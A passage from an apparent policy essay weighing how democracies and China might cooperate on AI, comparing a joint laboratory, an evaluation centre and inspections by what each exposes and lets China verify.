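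Inspectors could also interview staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that checks based on personnel are simple and could start at short notice, but their reliability is unclear. An engineer in Hangzhou who fears the police, for example, is unlikely to tell a British inspector much.

| Arrangement | Chinese staff on site | What China could learn | What China could check |
|---|---|---|---|
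| Joint laboratory | 250 | Many methods, and possibly the weights | Daily work on the shared model |
| Evaluation centre | About 40 | What the submitted models can do | The test results |
| Inspections | A few at a time | Mostly what the visits require | Agreed limits at the sites they can enter |

The democracies could also build a laboratory without China. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, so a project could recruit widely without either country. However, the count includes people who have lived in California for years and may not want to leave.

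For the four countries in this example, an evaluation centre with some inspections looks like the better start. It exposes far less, and the members could set it up while engineers spent the next five years working on stronger security for the weights. But China would gain no share in building the technology, so it would have strong reason to continue its own programme. If the joint laboratory was meant to replace the national programmes, an evaluation centre with inspections wouldn't achieve that.
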